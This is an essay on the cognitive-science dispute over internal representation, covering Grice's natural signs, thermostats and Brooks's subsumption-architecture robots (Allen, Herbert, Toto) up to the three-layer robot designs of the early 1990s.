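# The dispute over representation in cognitive science, from Brooks's robots to language models

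## What "representation" means and what the two sides claim

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, computer scientists, linguists, neuroscientists and philosophers. They usually explain how a person, an animal or a machine does something intelligent by appealing to internal representations, which are states inside the system that stand for something else, most often something outside it. On this kind of account, a rat finds its way back to food because a pattern in its brain stands for the layout of the place, and other processes in the brain use that pattern to work out a route. Representationalists hold that an explanation of cognition needs such states and operations on them. Anti-representationalists, a minority whose case grew stronger from the late 1980s, hold that cognition, or much of it, involves no such states, or that researchers explain it better without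 them.

The philosopher Andy Clark seems to have been the first to call this dispute the "representation wars", in *Predicting Peace* (2015), where he asked both sides to stop. Williams (2017) adopted the name in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars* and remarked that experiments do not appear able to settle the debates in any straightforward way. One reason is that the two sides often mean different things by "representation", so it helps to begin with cases that nobody disputes.

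### Vehicle, content and user

A road map, the word "bridge" and a red traffic light are all representations. Each has a physical form, which philosophers call the vehicle. The map is ink on paper, the word is a string of letters or sounds, and the light is a lamp behind red glass. Each also has a content. The map shows a bridge crossing the river at a certain village, the word applies to bridges, and the red light means that drivers are to stop. Finally, each has users, people who take the vehicle to stand for something. Without them, the paper and the lamp would not be about rivers or stopping.

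In *The Many Problems of Representation*, the psychologists Dienes and Perner distinguish a representation's target, the thing it is directed at, from its content, the way it presents that thing. Someone who thinks of "yesterday's party" and then of "my last birthday party" may have the same party in mind both times, presented differently. If the party was yesterday and the person thinks it was a week ago, the content does not match the target, and the thought is false. Some representations have no target. For example, a person who idly imagines a horse need not have a particular horse in mind.

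Resemblance is not enough to make a picture represent something without a user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of Judy, which looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy but is still a photograph of Judy. Resemblance also runs both ways, whereas Judy does not represent her photograph.

Cognitive scientists apply the same notion to a pattern of neural firing or a number in a computer's memory. Here the vehicle is inside the system, and if the representation is to have any effect there, its user must be inside too. The user of a road map is a person who can already see, read and think about bridges. If a neural pattern had a user like that, the user would need its own mind, with representations that needed a further reader, and so on without end. Philosophers call this inner reader a homunculus, or little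 man. As Dienes and Perner point out, no such reader exists in the nervous system, so an account of the mind cannot explain what its representations mean by appealing to people who interpret them, as an account of photographs can.

A theory can easily assume a homunculus, an observer inside the head, by accident. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn held that mental images are in some respects like pictures. As evidence, he cited maps in the visual cortex, where the layout of active cells preserves the layout of the image on the retina. Slezak (2001), in *Representation*, replied that these maps are pictures only for the theorist, since the fact that a scientist can look at them with a scanner does not imply that anything in the brain looks at them.

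The usual solution is to let the user be a mechanism that takes the vehicle as input and adjusts what the system does accordingly, without understanding anything. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, similarly describes a representation as something that stands between a producer that makes it and a consumer that uses it. A forester can count a tree's rings to learn its age, but nothing in the tree uses the rings, so they represent nothing to the tree.

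Opinions differ enormously on how little something can do and still count as a user of representations. In *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, de Sousa (1991) reported that some AI researchers were content to credit thermostats with simple beliefs, while the philosopher John Searle denied that any computer, however sophisticated, could genuinely represent anything. De Sousa replied to Searle by asking how representation gets into a brain if it can never get into a computer.

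### Natural signs and the possibility of error

A second distinction comes from the philosophy of language. In *Meaning* (1957), Grice compared two remarks: that a patient's spots mean measles, and that three rings of the bell on a bus mean the bus is full. If the patient does not have measles, the first remark is false. The second can be true even if the bus is not full, because the conductor may have rung the bell by mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. A natural sign reliably goes with something else, as smoke goes with fire, and cannot misrepresent it. An observer may draw the wrong conclusion from smoke, but the mistake is in the inference.

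The distinction matters because brains are full of natural signs. Light, sound and touch cause neural activity in regular ways. But most philosophers require that whatever can represent can also misrepresent, that is, present things as they are not. Martínez lists this among the widely agreed constraints on any theory of representation, with the example of scrub jays misled about where their food is. A theory on which a cell represents whatever reliably causes it to fire does not meet this requirement. Suppose that some state in a farmer's brain occurs whenever a cow is present, and may also occur when a horse passes on a dark night. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "cow, or horse on a dark night", and a farmer who takes the horse for a cow has made no mistake. Any other apparent error disappears in the same way, by adding its cause to the list. Yet people and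 animals do make mistakes, and a theory of representation is meant partly to explain them. Commands need a slightly different treatment, because a traffic light stuck on red states nothing false, though drivers would be right to disregard it.

Slezak does not accept the requirement. He argued that misrepresentation is a worry only for a theorist who takes the position of an outside interpreter and can compare the inner state with the world. The system itself never makes that comparison, and in Slezak's view the correctness of a representation plays no part in how the system works. This is a minority opinion, but it has some force against theories that assign content to a brain state without showing what difference the content makes inside the brain.

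A thermostat shows how fine the line between a natural sign and a representation can be. An old-fashioned one contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. At a certain point it closes a circuit that turns on the furnace. The strip is a natural sign of temperature, and the philosopher Fred Dretske thought it was also a representation. As Stich (1990) explains the view in *Building Belief*, a representation is a natural sign that has acquired the job of indicating something, and the thermostat's designer gave the strip that job. If someone puts a hot lamp beside the thermostat in a cold room, the strip still bends as it should for its own temperature, so it is still an accurate natural sign of that temperature. It fails only at its job, which is to indicate the temperature of the room.

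A road map may show a bridge where there is none. A driver who uses it to plan a route while miles from the river will end up on the bank with no way across, and it is hard to explain that journey without mentioning what the map showed. The thermostat's behaviour is much easier to explain without mentioning content, in terms of heat, bending, current and ignition, and a sceptic will say that this explanation is complete. The map is a stronger case of representation than the thermostat's strip because the driver can consult it far from the river, compare routes on it and be misled by it. Its meaning still depends on people, since mapmakers and drivers supply it just as the designer supplies the strip's. Dretske, who liked to describe beliefs as maps by which we steer, held that learning can give inner states their functions without a designer. Critics doubt that this makes those states more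 like the map than like the strip.

### Why representation became the basic notion

For much of the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists, especially in the United States, refused on principle to explain behaviour by inner representations. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner explained the behaviour of animals and people by the stimuli they received and the rewards that had followed their past responses. Slezak describes the "cognitive revolution", which displaced behaviourism from the 1950s onwards, as a "re-discovery of the indispensability of internal representations", and Williams also dates the concept's central place to this change.

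Part of the attraction was that people act on how they take things to be. In Martínez's example, you may jump out of the way of an approaching cab or hail it, depending on what you want. Either response fits the distant cab, not merely the light on your retina. Everyday talk of beliefs and desires handles such cases easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, defenders of beliefs and desires point out that we have no other way of making sense of each other's behaviour. Behaviourists had objected that such inner states were unscientific.

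The computer seemed to answer the objection by showing that a physical process could work in keeping with what its symbols mean, with no reader inside it. A machine given the strings "p" and "if p then q", together with a rule for writing down whatever follows "then", will write "q". The machine responds only to the shapes of the symbols, yet whenever the first two strings are true, so is the third. This approach also explained how a finite brain could have an unlimited number of thoughts, since a small stock of symbols and a few rules for combining them can produce endlessly many expressions. The approach has so many names, among them the "physical symbol hypothesis" and "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", that Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, despaired of choosing one as standard.

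In AI, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the idea of representation suggested a division of labour. Suppose a robot has to push a box into the next room. A perception program turns its camera images into symbolic descriptions of the box, the walls and the door. Together these form a world model, which the robot can consult instead of looking. A central program uses the model to search for a sequence of steps that would get the box into the next room, and motor programs carry out the steps. The robot senses, models, plans and acts, in that order, and all the intelligence seems to lie in the middle two stages.

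Critics have sometimes drawn this picture more crudely than its defenders would, but real theories came close to parts of it. In a much admired 1982 account of vision, the neuroscientist David Marr treated seeing as a series of stages, each of which reorganises the information from the one before. An early stage blurs the image and then finds edges by calculating where brightness changes most steeply, which takes a second derivative. De Sousa asked whether the eye must therefore know calculus. A stone falls according to a law of motion without knowing it, whereas a cook who has memorised a recipe follows the recipe itself. The edge-finding stage lies somewhere between these two cases. A successful computer model of it does not settle where, because a programmer can write equations for the stone as well.

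### The doubters and their three claims

Doubts about internal representations are older than computers. Slezak traces them to 1683, when the French theologian Antoine Arnauld attacked Nicolas Malebranche's theory that the mind perceives objects only through ideas that represent them. The later anti-representationalists drew mostly on more recent writers. James Gibson, an American psychologist of perception, held that animals see by picking up what they need from the light around them as they move, not by building a replica of the world in their heads. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, denied that everyday skill and common sense consist of facts and rules that a programmer could write down. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela denied that the nervous system takes in information and forms a picture of an outside world. They held that the surroundings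 merely trigger changes whose course depends on the system's own structure. These positions are not a single doctrine, and Dreyfus's objection, for instance, applies to explicit symbols and rules but leaves room for other kinds of representation.

Much of the later argument confuses three claims that need different evidence. The first is that nothing inside the brain or the robot deserves to be called a representation. The second is that representations do not help explanation, whatever the brain may contain. Stich defended a version of this in 1983, arguing that a computer's operations depend on the shapes of its symbols and never on their meaning, so a psychology modelled on the computer can keep the symbols and leave out their meaning. Anthony Chemero later made a similar division between what cognitive systems contain and how best to explain them. The third claim is that the word "representation"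 is too unclear for anyone to assess the other two.

Anyone who thinks the word "representation" is too unclear cannot consistently claim that brains contain no representations, since that claim uses the same word. A representationalist who answers the complaint with a precise definition must still show that something in the brain fits it and that calling it a representation explains something. Any of these claims may also apply to only some cognition. Williams observes that one can agree with Ramsey that scientists call far too many things representations and still think that some theories describe real ones.

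A favourite example of the difference is a person running to catch a ball. The runner's brain could estimate the ball's starting position and acceleration, calculate where it will land and direct the legs there. Alternatively, the runner may move so that the ball appears to travel at a constant speed, which leads to the right place without calculating the landing point. Martínez reports the second explanation as one in which representations play no meaningful role. Dienes and Perner also accept that the runner need not represent the ball's path, but they disagree that this rules out representation. They argue that the runner must still keep track of the angle of their gaze, and that an inner state that does this is about the angle, so it is a representation, if a "brutally minimal" one. They call the step from "poorer representations than we thought" to "no representations" a non sequitur.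 The two sides disagree about whether keeping track of an angle is enough to count as representation, so film of the runner would not settle the dispute.

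## Brooks's robots and his case against internal models, 1986 to 1991

Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the anti-representationalists their best-known evidence, a series of robots that moved around busy offices and laboratories without a stored model of them. *Intelligence without Representation*, which he finished in 1987 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991, made his case through a conclusion and a hypothesis. The conclusion was that in very simple intelligence, explicit representations and models of the world just get in the way, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. The hypothesis was that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". Brooks drew the conclusion from his experience with a few robots. The hypothesis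 goes beyond this evidence to most of intelligence, including ours, although "bulkiest" allows that some part may use representations.

Brooks had earlier worked with internal models himself. In the early 1980s he published several papers on planning and on reasoning with symbolic models, according to Jordanous (2020), a history also titled *Intelligence without Representation*. In a 1997 interview he said that the mathematics had come to seem too complicated to be what animals do. An insect flies and finds its way with about a hundred thousand neurons, and he did not believe it was doing calculations like his.

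### Abstraction, flight and evolution

AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s did well on problems that people had already put into symbols. In one of Brooks's examples, a researcher tells a planning program only that a person can sit on a chair and can stand on one. These facts are enough to solve a familiar puzzle in which a hungry person must reach a banana hanging from the ceiling, but they leave out almost everything by which anyone would recognise a chair, such as its possible shapes and sizes, how strong it has to be and what people make it from. No vision program of the time could find an arbitrary chair in an arbitrary picture, and nobody gave a program the banana puzzle as a photograph. The researcher looked at the scene, judged that only the person, the chair and the banana mattered, and typed in the result, so the program only had to search. Brooks thought this judgement was the essence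 of intelligence and the hard part of the problem.

He made a similar point about MYCIN, a program that used expert rules to diagnose bacterial infections but had no model of what a human being is. If a user reported that a patient had a burst aorta and was losing a pint of blood every minute, MYCIN would search for a bacterial cause.

This argument counts only against descriptions that researchers write by hand. A program that worked out its own descriptions from camera images would avoid this objection and still contain internal representations. Brooks also doubted the researchers' descriptions because they came from introspection, which he thought a poor guide to what brains use.

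Brooks made the same point with a story about artificial flight. Some researchers of the 1890s, trying to build a flying machine, travel by time machine to the 1980s and spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. Back home, knowing that flight is possible, they copy what they saw and make great progress on the seats and the double-glazed windows. Brooks thought that AI researchers were in the same position. Reasoning and expert knowledge are the parts of the mind that we can observe in ourselves, but studying them may reveal little about what makes the mind work.

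Brooks judged which parts of intelligence were hard by how long evolution had taken over each step. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) dated the first single-celled organisms to roughly 3.5 billion years ago, insects to 450 million, the immediate predecessors of the great apes to 18 million and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language, reasoning and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once an animal can move about in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He considered another explanation, that the later steps came faster because symbols had evolved, in which case AI researchers would be right to start with symbols. He replied that robots with symbolic models performed worse than his own, but the performance of 1980s robots is little evidence of which steps were hard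 for evolution.

### Dividing a robot by activity

The usual robot sensed its surroundings, modelled them, planned and acted, in that order, with at least one part for each stage. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks objected that such a robot cannot run until someone has built a version of every part, and that changing one part may force changes in its neighbours.

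In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) also criticized the speed of earlier robots that relied on internal models. Shakey, which researchers at the institute SRI had built in the late 1960s, and the Stanford Cart were "excruciatingly slow", even though they used the most powerful computers available and worked in specially prepared surroundings that hardly changed. Most of the computing went into perception and building the model. Even slow changes could cause trouble. As the sun moved during the Cart's runs, the shifting shadows upset the program that estimated the robot's position.

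Brooks divided his robots by activity instead. Each control layer connects sensing to action on its own and produces one kind of behaviour. In 1986 he listed eight levels of competence for a builder to aim for in turn. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. The builder tests the first layer thoroughly, never alters it, and adds further layers to it, so a working robot exists from early on. If a higher layer is too slow to produce an output in time, the lower ones still produce sensible behaviour.

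The remaining levels include building a map, planning routes and reasoning about identifiable objects. In the same paper, Brooks wrote that map making was "of crucial importance" for a robot in human surroundings. In 1986, his division by activity was a proposal about how to build robots, and it did not rule out representations.

### Finite state machines and their wires

A control layer in Brooks's robots is a small network of finite state machines. A finite state machine is a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when a certain input arrives or a timer runs out. A coin-operated turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a passenger's push locks it again. Brooks's machines can also hold a few numbers and do simple calculations on them, such as adding two forces. None of the machines he had written by 1986 needed more than sixteen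 states.

Wires connect the output of one machine to the inputs of others, in a pattern the designer fixes in advance. Messages have a fixed length, 1 bit on two small robots and 24 bits on larger ones. On the first robot the wires existed only in software, because a computer elsewhere in the laboratory simulated all the machines. Each input keeps only the latest message, even if the machine has not read the one before it, and senders receive no acknowledgement. In 1991 Brooks wrote that it was not unusual for a machine to send ten messages for every one the receiver examined. The machines share no memory and do not run in step, and none is in charge of the others.

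A new control layer influences an older one by tapping into its wires in one of two ways. In suppression, the new wire joins an old one at a machine's input. A message on the new wire enters the machine as if it came from the usual sender, whose own messages are blocked for a set period, called the time constant. In inhibition, the new wire ends at a machine's output, and a message on it blocks that output for the set period without replacing it. In both cases the older machines keep computing as before. Brooks called the design a subsumption architecture because the higher layers take over, or subsume, the roles of the lower ones.

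In the first version of the design, one message could take over a wire for a long time. By 1990 Brooks had cut this to two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds on most of his robots. A higher control layer now had to keep sending messages to stay in control, and if it stopped for any reason, control went straight back to the layer below.

### Allen passes a box

The first robot with this architecture was Allen, which was about 17 inches wide and 30 inches tall. The 1985 version of Brooks's robot paper described the control system operating a detailed simulation of a robot, and the 1986 version described it operating Allen. Twelve sonars sat in a ring around Allen's body, 30 degrees apart. Once a second they sent out pulses of ultrasound, and the time each echo took to return gave the distance to an object in that direction.

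The bottom control layer treats every echo as an object that pushes the robot away, with a force that falls off as the square of the distance. An object at half the distance therefore pushes four times as hard. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances, and u₁, u₂ and so on are arrows of length 1 that point from the robot towards the objects, the total force is

F = −(u₁/d₁² + u₂/d₂² + …).

The minus sign makes the force point away from the objects. The second control layer produces a random heading about every ten seconds and treats it as a force that pulls the robot.

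Suppose Allen is running with these two control layers. A box stands one metre away, 30 degrees left of straight ahead, and nothing else returns an echo. In arbitrary units, the box pushes Allen away with a strength of 1, and the random heading is straight ahead with a strength of 2. These figures are made up for illustration, but the machines and messages are those of the 1986 paper.

1. The machine called Sonar discards invalid readings and sends out a map, which is a list of the directions and distances of the echoes as measured from the robot. Here it has one entry, 30 degrees left at one metre. The map goes to two machines, Collide and Feelforce.
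2. Collide sends a message only if the map shows something dead ahead. Nothing is there, so it sends none. Feelforce adds up the pushes and sends the result, a strength of 1 directed away from the box, to Runaway and Avoid.
3. If the force exceeds a threshold, Runaway sends a command to a machine called Turn. On its own, this command would make Allen turn 150 degrees to the right and retreat.
4. Meanwhile a machine called Wander has sent Avoid the heading. Avoid adds the pull and the push, which gives a direction about 24 degrees to the right of straight ahead. If the resulting movement would take less than a second, Avoid sends nothing. Otherwise it sends a command along a wire that suppresses the input of Turn, so this command enters Turn in place of Runaway's.
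5. Turn rotates the robot by 24 degrees and passes the command on to Forward. Until Forward has finished, Turn loses any further commands that reach it.
6. Forward drives the robot ahead. If someone now steps in front of it, the next map has an entry dead ahead, Collide sends Forward a halt message, and the robot stops.
7. Forward sends out a reading of how far the wheels have turned. The arrival of this message resets Turn, which can then accept a new command.

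The order of events can vary because nothing synchronises the messages. If Runaway's command reached Turn before Avoid's, Allen would retreat first and Avoid's message would be lost, but the robot would still not hit the box.

The third control layer, which explores, is more complicated. When Allen has been idle for a few seconds, one machine inhibits Wander to keep the robot still and starts a search for an open corridor. Brooks planned to use stereo cameras for the search, but in 1986 Allen was still using its sonars. A machine called Pathplan receives the goal as an angle and a distance, and sends Avoid headings that replace the random ones. Because Avoid still steers around obstacles, which takes the robot off course, another machine keeps a running total of its actual movements. Pathplan uses this total to correct the heading until Allen is close to the goal. Brooks reported in 1987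 that the three control layers had been running on Allen for well over a year.

### What the messages stand for

Someone who watches Allen pass the box will probably say that it saw the box and chose a way round. Brooks thought such descriptions come from the observer. He cited the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who observed that an ant's path along a beach is complicated mainly because the beach is. In section 5.1 of *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks wrote that only the observer credits the robot with a central representation or central control, and that the robot itself is a collection of competing behaviours.

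Brooks then made the stronger claim that his robots have no representations of the traditional kind, even within a single control layer. At most, he wrote, one machine passes a number to another, and the number can be interpreted only by looking at the state of both machines.

Feelforce's message shows what he meant. It contains only a strength and a direction. It means "something is close, ahead and to the left" because Feelforce computes it from echoes by a certain formula, and because Runaway and Avoid use it to steer the robot the other way. Runaway moves the robot away if the message's strength is high enough, whereas Avoid uses the message as one term in a sum.

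This is a good argument that the message is not a symbol with its own meaning that any part of the system could use, but a weak one that the message represents nothing, because undisputed representations also depend on their surroundings. A red light over a road means that drivers should stop, while a red light on the back of a car means that the car is there or is braking. Feelforce and Runaway are also a producer and a consumer in Martínez's sense, so Brooks's reason for not calling the message a representation is close to a reason for calling it one.

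The messages can also be wrong. Ultrasound may glance off a smooth wall and never return, leaving a gap in Sonar's map where the wall is. If the map is supposed to show obstacles, it misrepresents the room, like the thermostat beside the hot lamp. Anyone who doubts that the thermostat misrepresents anything will doubt that the map does too.

Pathplan is a harder case for the sceptic. Brooks reported in 1986 that faulty sonar readings sometimes produced a goal on the far side of a wall. Allen would drive up to the wall, stop where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall roughly cancelled out, and stay there until an idle timer started a new search. The natural explanation refers to a place that the robot was heading for and could not reach. Allen is like the driver whose map shows a bridge that does not exist. The stored angle and distance guide its movements even though they concern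 something its sonars are not detecting at that moment.

Brooks had anticipated the general objection, writing that an "extremist" might say the robots do have representations that are merely implicit in the numbers and the wiring. He was unhappy calling such things representations because they differ too much from standard ones. There are no variables for a reasoning process to fill in, as there are in a planning rule about "any block X on any block Y", no rules to select by matching patterns, and no choices to make. These are all differences from symbolic AI, and they would show that the robots lack representations only if nothing but the structures of symbolic AI could count as representations. Brooks offered no argument for that, and Jordanous observes that he never directly defined "representation" in the paper.

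### Brooks's later account of his slogan

Some early readers took "representation" in Brooks's title in a narrow sense. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply in the same volume of the journal, Kirsh (1991) noted that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose messages vary with features of the world. If that counts as representation, Brooks accepts representation. Kirsh concluded that by "representation" Brooks must mean symbolic representations, which a system can combine and manipulate, and probably conceptual ones.

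Brooks's own vocabulary supports Kirsh. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* he wrote that "the internal representation used" in Allen's bottom control layer treated each sonar return as a repulsive force. This is the same message whose interpretation had seemed doubtful in 1987. The paper also contains his "physical grounding hypothesis", that an intelligent system's representations must be connected to the physical world through sensors and motors. He argued that once a researcher accepts this, the need for traditional symbolic representations soon fades. In his view, the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and contains every detail, and the robot has only to sense it "appropriately and often enough".

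Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, asked whether Brooks was proposing to ground representations or do without them. Müller thought Brooks's remark about the world as its own model committed Brooks to doing without them.

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks rejected the charge that he advocated "absolutely no representation of the world". He wrote that he had opposed only the representation schemes of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals. Robots could have representations that are partial models of the world, in a form that depends on the task. He restated the thesis of the earlier paper as the claim that intelligent behaviour does not require "explicit manipulable internal representations". In 1987 he had said that his robots never used tokens to which one could attach any semantics. He now wrote that the messages between machines have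 no built-in meaning, but that their meanings depend on the dynamics the designer has put into both sender and receiver.

He also gave an example of the kind of representation he could accept. Philip Agre and David Chapman had written Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which bees chase the player. A traditional program would name each bee, such as Bee-27, and keep track of it. Pengi uses "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now", which may refer to different bees at different times. It does not have to tell the bees apart, because their identities make no difference to what it should do. Philosophers call such a representation deictic, meaning that what it refers to depends on the situation of whoever uses it, as with "here" and "you".

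In 1991 Brooks denied that his robots had a central model of the world or symbols that a reasoning program could manipulate, and he thought that most intelligence could do without these, but he did not rule out every kind of representation inside the robots. His position was a substantial claim about how to build intelligent systems and how brains work, though narrower than the title "Intelligence without representation" suggests. By then one of his robots, Toto, could build a map of its surroundings, and he presented it as support for his approach.

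Müller went further and concluded that Brooks's systems have "as much or as little representation as traditional AI". On this view, their distinctive feature is the lack of central control. This seems to me to understate the difference. Müller's own comparison ranks robots by how much they abstract from their sensor signals, and it places Brooks's machines mostly among those that detect simple features, below those that use maps and logic. Allen's picture of its surroundings lasted about a second before a new one replaced it. Shakey could plan a route through a room from its model alone, but Allen had nothing it could use in that way except the goal in its exploring layer.

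### What the robots achieved, and the limits Brooks admitted

Brooks said that his approach should be judged only by its performance. By 1986 his robot Allen had spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks noted that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". With only the bottom control layer running, Allen would find an open space and stay there until someone came near. Two people could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives.

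Tom and Jerry, two identical robots made from toy cars, showed how little computing such behaviour needs. Each had three infrared sensors in front and one behind, which detected only whether something was within a set distance. Every wire carried a single bit, and the whole program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates. The program had three control layers. The bottom layer avoided obstacles, the second made the car wander, and the third drove it towards anything that moved. Because the bottom layer still stopped the car when something was too close, Tom and Jerry followed things at a short distance, though no machine in the network was programmed to keep that distance.

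In *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks claimed that, as of mid-1987, his robots were the most reactive real-time mobile robots in existence. He wrote that most others were still making individual experimental runs in unchanging environments, while his started at the flick of a switch and ran among people until their batteries were flat. He thought their intelligence was closer to that of simple insects than to that of bacteria, and he aimed to reach the level of a simple insect within two years.

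Brooks judged that Allen did better than the Cart on comparable tasks, with much less computation. He also wrote that Shakey could certainly not have done what Allen did. But Shakey did different tasks, which involved planning, and Allen's performance doesn't show that it could have done them. The evidence supports (C), about very simple intelligence, much better than it supports (H).

Brooks acknowledged in 1987 that serious questions remained about how many control layers a robot could have before their interactions became too complicated, how complex its behaviour could become without central representations, and whether fixed networks of simple machines could support learning and other higher functions. He had run at most three layers on a physical robot and six in simulation. He was working on another robot, Herbert, that would need about fourteen to collect empty soda cans from people's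 desks.

When audiences objected that his robots could not do a particular task, Brooks replied in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that nobody complains when a medical program cannot climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. He admitted that his critics had a point in one respect, since he claimed to have found the foundation of all intelligence, but he answered that symbolic AI made an equally large claim and that its supporters also worked towards it step by step. In 1991 he denied that he had exaggerated for effect and that he privately expected robots to need a symbolic reasoner on top. He believed that his approach could cover human intelligence as well, and he called this an empirical question. In 1990 he had listed several unsolved problems, including how to make more than about a dozen behaviour-producing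 modules work together and how to combine information from several senses when a task requires it.

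## Maps, plans and absent things as objections to Brooks

Critics thought that robots able to get around a crowded room were poor evidence for Brooks's hypothesis that most of intelligence does not need representations. Insects can get around rooms too, but this does not show that people can plan a wedding without representing the guests. Roboticists treated the objection as a practical one and asked how much more a robot could do before it needed a map or a plan. Philosophers asked whether some tasks need internal representations because of what the tasks are about, however good the engineering is.

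### Herbert and the soda cans

Herbert, which collected soda cans, was the most ambitious robot that Brooks's group built with the subsumption architecture in the 1980s. Brooks explained in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that Herbert's parts communicated mainly through the world. The part that found cans, using a stripe of laser light, drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can, but sent the arm no message. The machines controlling the arm monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped turning.

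Gat (1998), a roboticist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, called Herbert's abilities impressive even by the standards of the late 1990s in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. But Gat also wrote that Herbert was very unreliable, with no record of it ever completing a whole retrieval without a fault, and that no later robot relying on subsumption alone had matched it. Gat suspected that the architecture had reached its limits.

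Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried the architecture themselves, offered a reason in 1991. A higher control layer taps into the wires of a lower one, so its designer has to know how the lower one works inside. Hartley and Pipitone found that even a small change to a low layer, or to the vehicle, could force them to redesign the whole controller. Brooks had made much the same complaint about robots that sense, model, plan and act. The two also found that communication through the world was seldom useful, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. Herbert's wheels, for instance, might stop because a can was within reach or because someone was standing in the way.

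These complaints are about how the layers interact and do not show that Herbert needed a model of the office. Gat's other examples support this reading. Tooth, a shoebox-sized robot from 1989, searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Rocky III did something similar outdoors a year later. Both ran dozens of trials without failing, although Tooth had only two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. Their higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. Gat acknowledged that Herbert had a harder job, since it had to find its cans by vision. Tooth and Rocky III had a different weakness, as nobody could give them a new task without rewriting their control program.

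### Toto's map

Herbert kept no record of the offices it had visited, but Maja Mataric, a student of Brooks, built a robot called Toto that recorded where it had been. Her report, *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation*, describes Toto as having a ring of sonars, a compass and three control layers. The lowest layer consisted of reflex-like rules that kept Toto clear of obstacles and, in combination, made it follow the edges of rooms and furniture.

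The second layer picked out landmarks from the robot's own movement. If the sonars kept detecting something close on the right while the compass heading stayed the same, Toto was passing a wall on its right. If they detected something close on both sides for long enough, Toto was in a corridor.

The third layer stored the landmarks without a central map. Each landmark had its own behaviour, a small piece of control program that held the landmark's type, compass heading and rough size and had links to the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. Whenever the second layer detected a landmark, all these behaviours compared it with their own at the same time. The one that matched became active, marking Toto's location. If none matched, an unused behaviour stored the new landmark. Because the comparisons ran in parallel, Toto could find its place on a large map as quickly as on a small one.

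Toto found routes by spreading activation, in which a signal starts at one behaviour and passes along the links to the others. Suppose, in an invented layout, that Toto is in a corridor and someone chooses a storeroom door as its goal. One route follows a 4-metre wall and the other a 12-metre wall. The behaviour for the door sends a signal to both its neighbours, and each adds the length of its own wall before passing the signal on. The behaviour for the corridor receives a total of 4 from one side and 12 from the other, so Toto sets off towards the side with the smaller total. If the short way is blocked, Toto fails to arrive at the landmark it should reach next, updates the map, and takes the long way. No part of the robot holds the whole route, because the signals at each landmark indicate only which way to go next. Mataric tested Toto in a cluttered office in more than 40 trials over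 two months.

Brooks could present Toto as support for his approach because it had no central model and no separate planning program to consult one. The map was made of the same kind of parts as the rest of the robot, and the parts that stored the landmarks also steered the robot towards them. Representationalists could point out that each of these parts stood for a place where Toto usually was not, that the robot used them to reach such places, and that they could be wrong, as when a link remained in the map after someone had blocked the passage. Toto's map therefore has the features that made the road map a clear case of representation, and its user is inside the robot. Mataric wrote of integrating a "map representation" into a reactive robot. The roboticists Jiang and Arkin (2015), looking back on this work, counted Toto among the attempts to overcome the limits of robots without a world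 model. Toto is good evidence for Brooks's narrower claim of 1991, but it counts against a literal reading of his earlier title.

### The planner comes back

Other roboticists reintroduced planning more openly. Around 1990, at least three groups arrived at similar designs more or less independently. Jonathan Connell, who had programmed Herbert, was one of the designers. Each design had three parts, which Gat calls the controller, the deliberator and the sequencer. The controller was fast and linked sensors to motors, the deliberator was a slow planner, and the sequencer sat between them and chose which of the controller's skills to use at a given moment.

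Gat thought the designs were similar because of what a robot has to store. A planner's stored information describes the world as it was, or as it should become, and it goes wrong when the world changes while the planner is working. Gat mentioned "running researcher syndrome", in which the researcher has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop button. A robot that stores almost nothing avoids this problem but depends on its sensors at every moment, and a smooth wall can disappear from its sonar readings. Gat remarked that such a robot might do well to remember the wall it detected a moment ago. The three-part design therefore separates a controller that stores little or nothing, a sequencer that keeps memories of the past, and a deliberator that makes predictions about the future.

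In one event of a 1993 contest, Alfred, a robot with this design, had to search a maze for a coffeepot and deliver it to a given place. It had an accurate map of the maze but not its own position on the map. Alfred found a wall, followed it, and recorded its turns. After each turn, the deliberator checked whether the sequence fitted only one place on the map. Once it did, the deliberator had Alfred's position and planned paths to the places where the coffeepot might be. Even the controller needed a little memory. If a sonar reading suddenly put the wall much further away than before, Alfred ignored the reading and turned back to its last reliable heading. It stopped if it had travelled two metres without a good reading.

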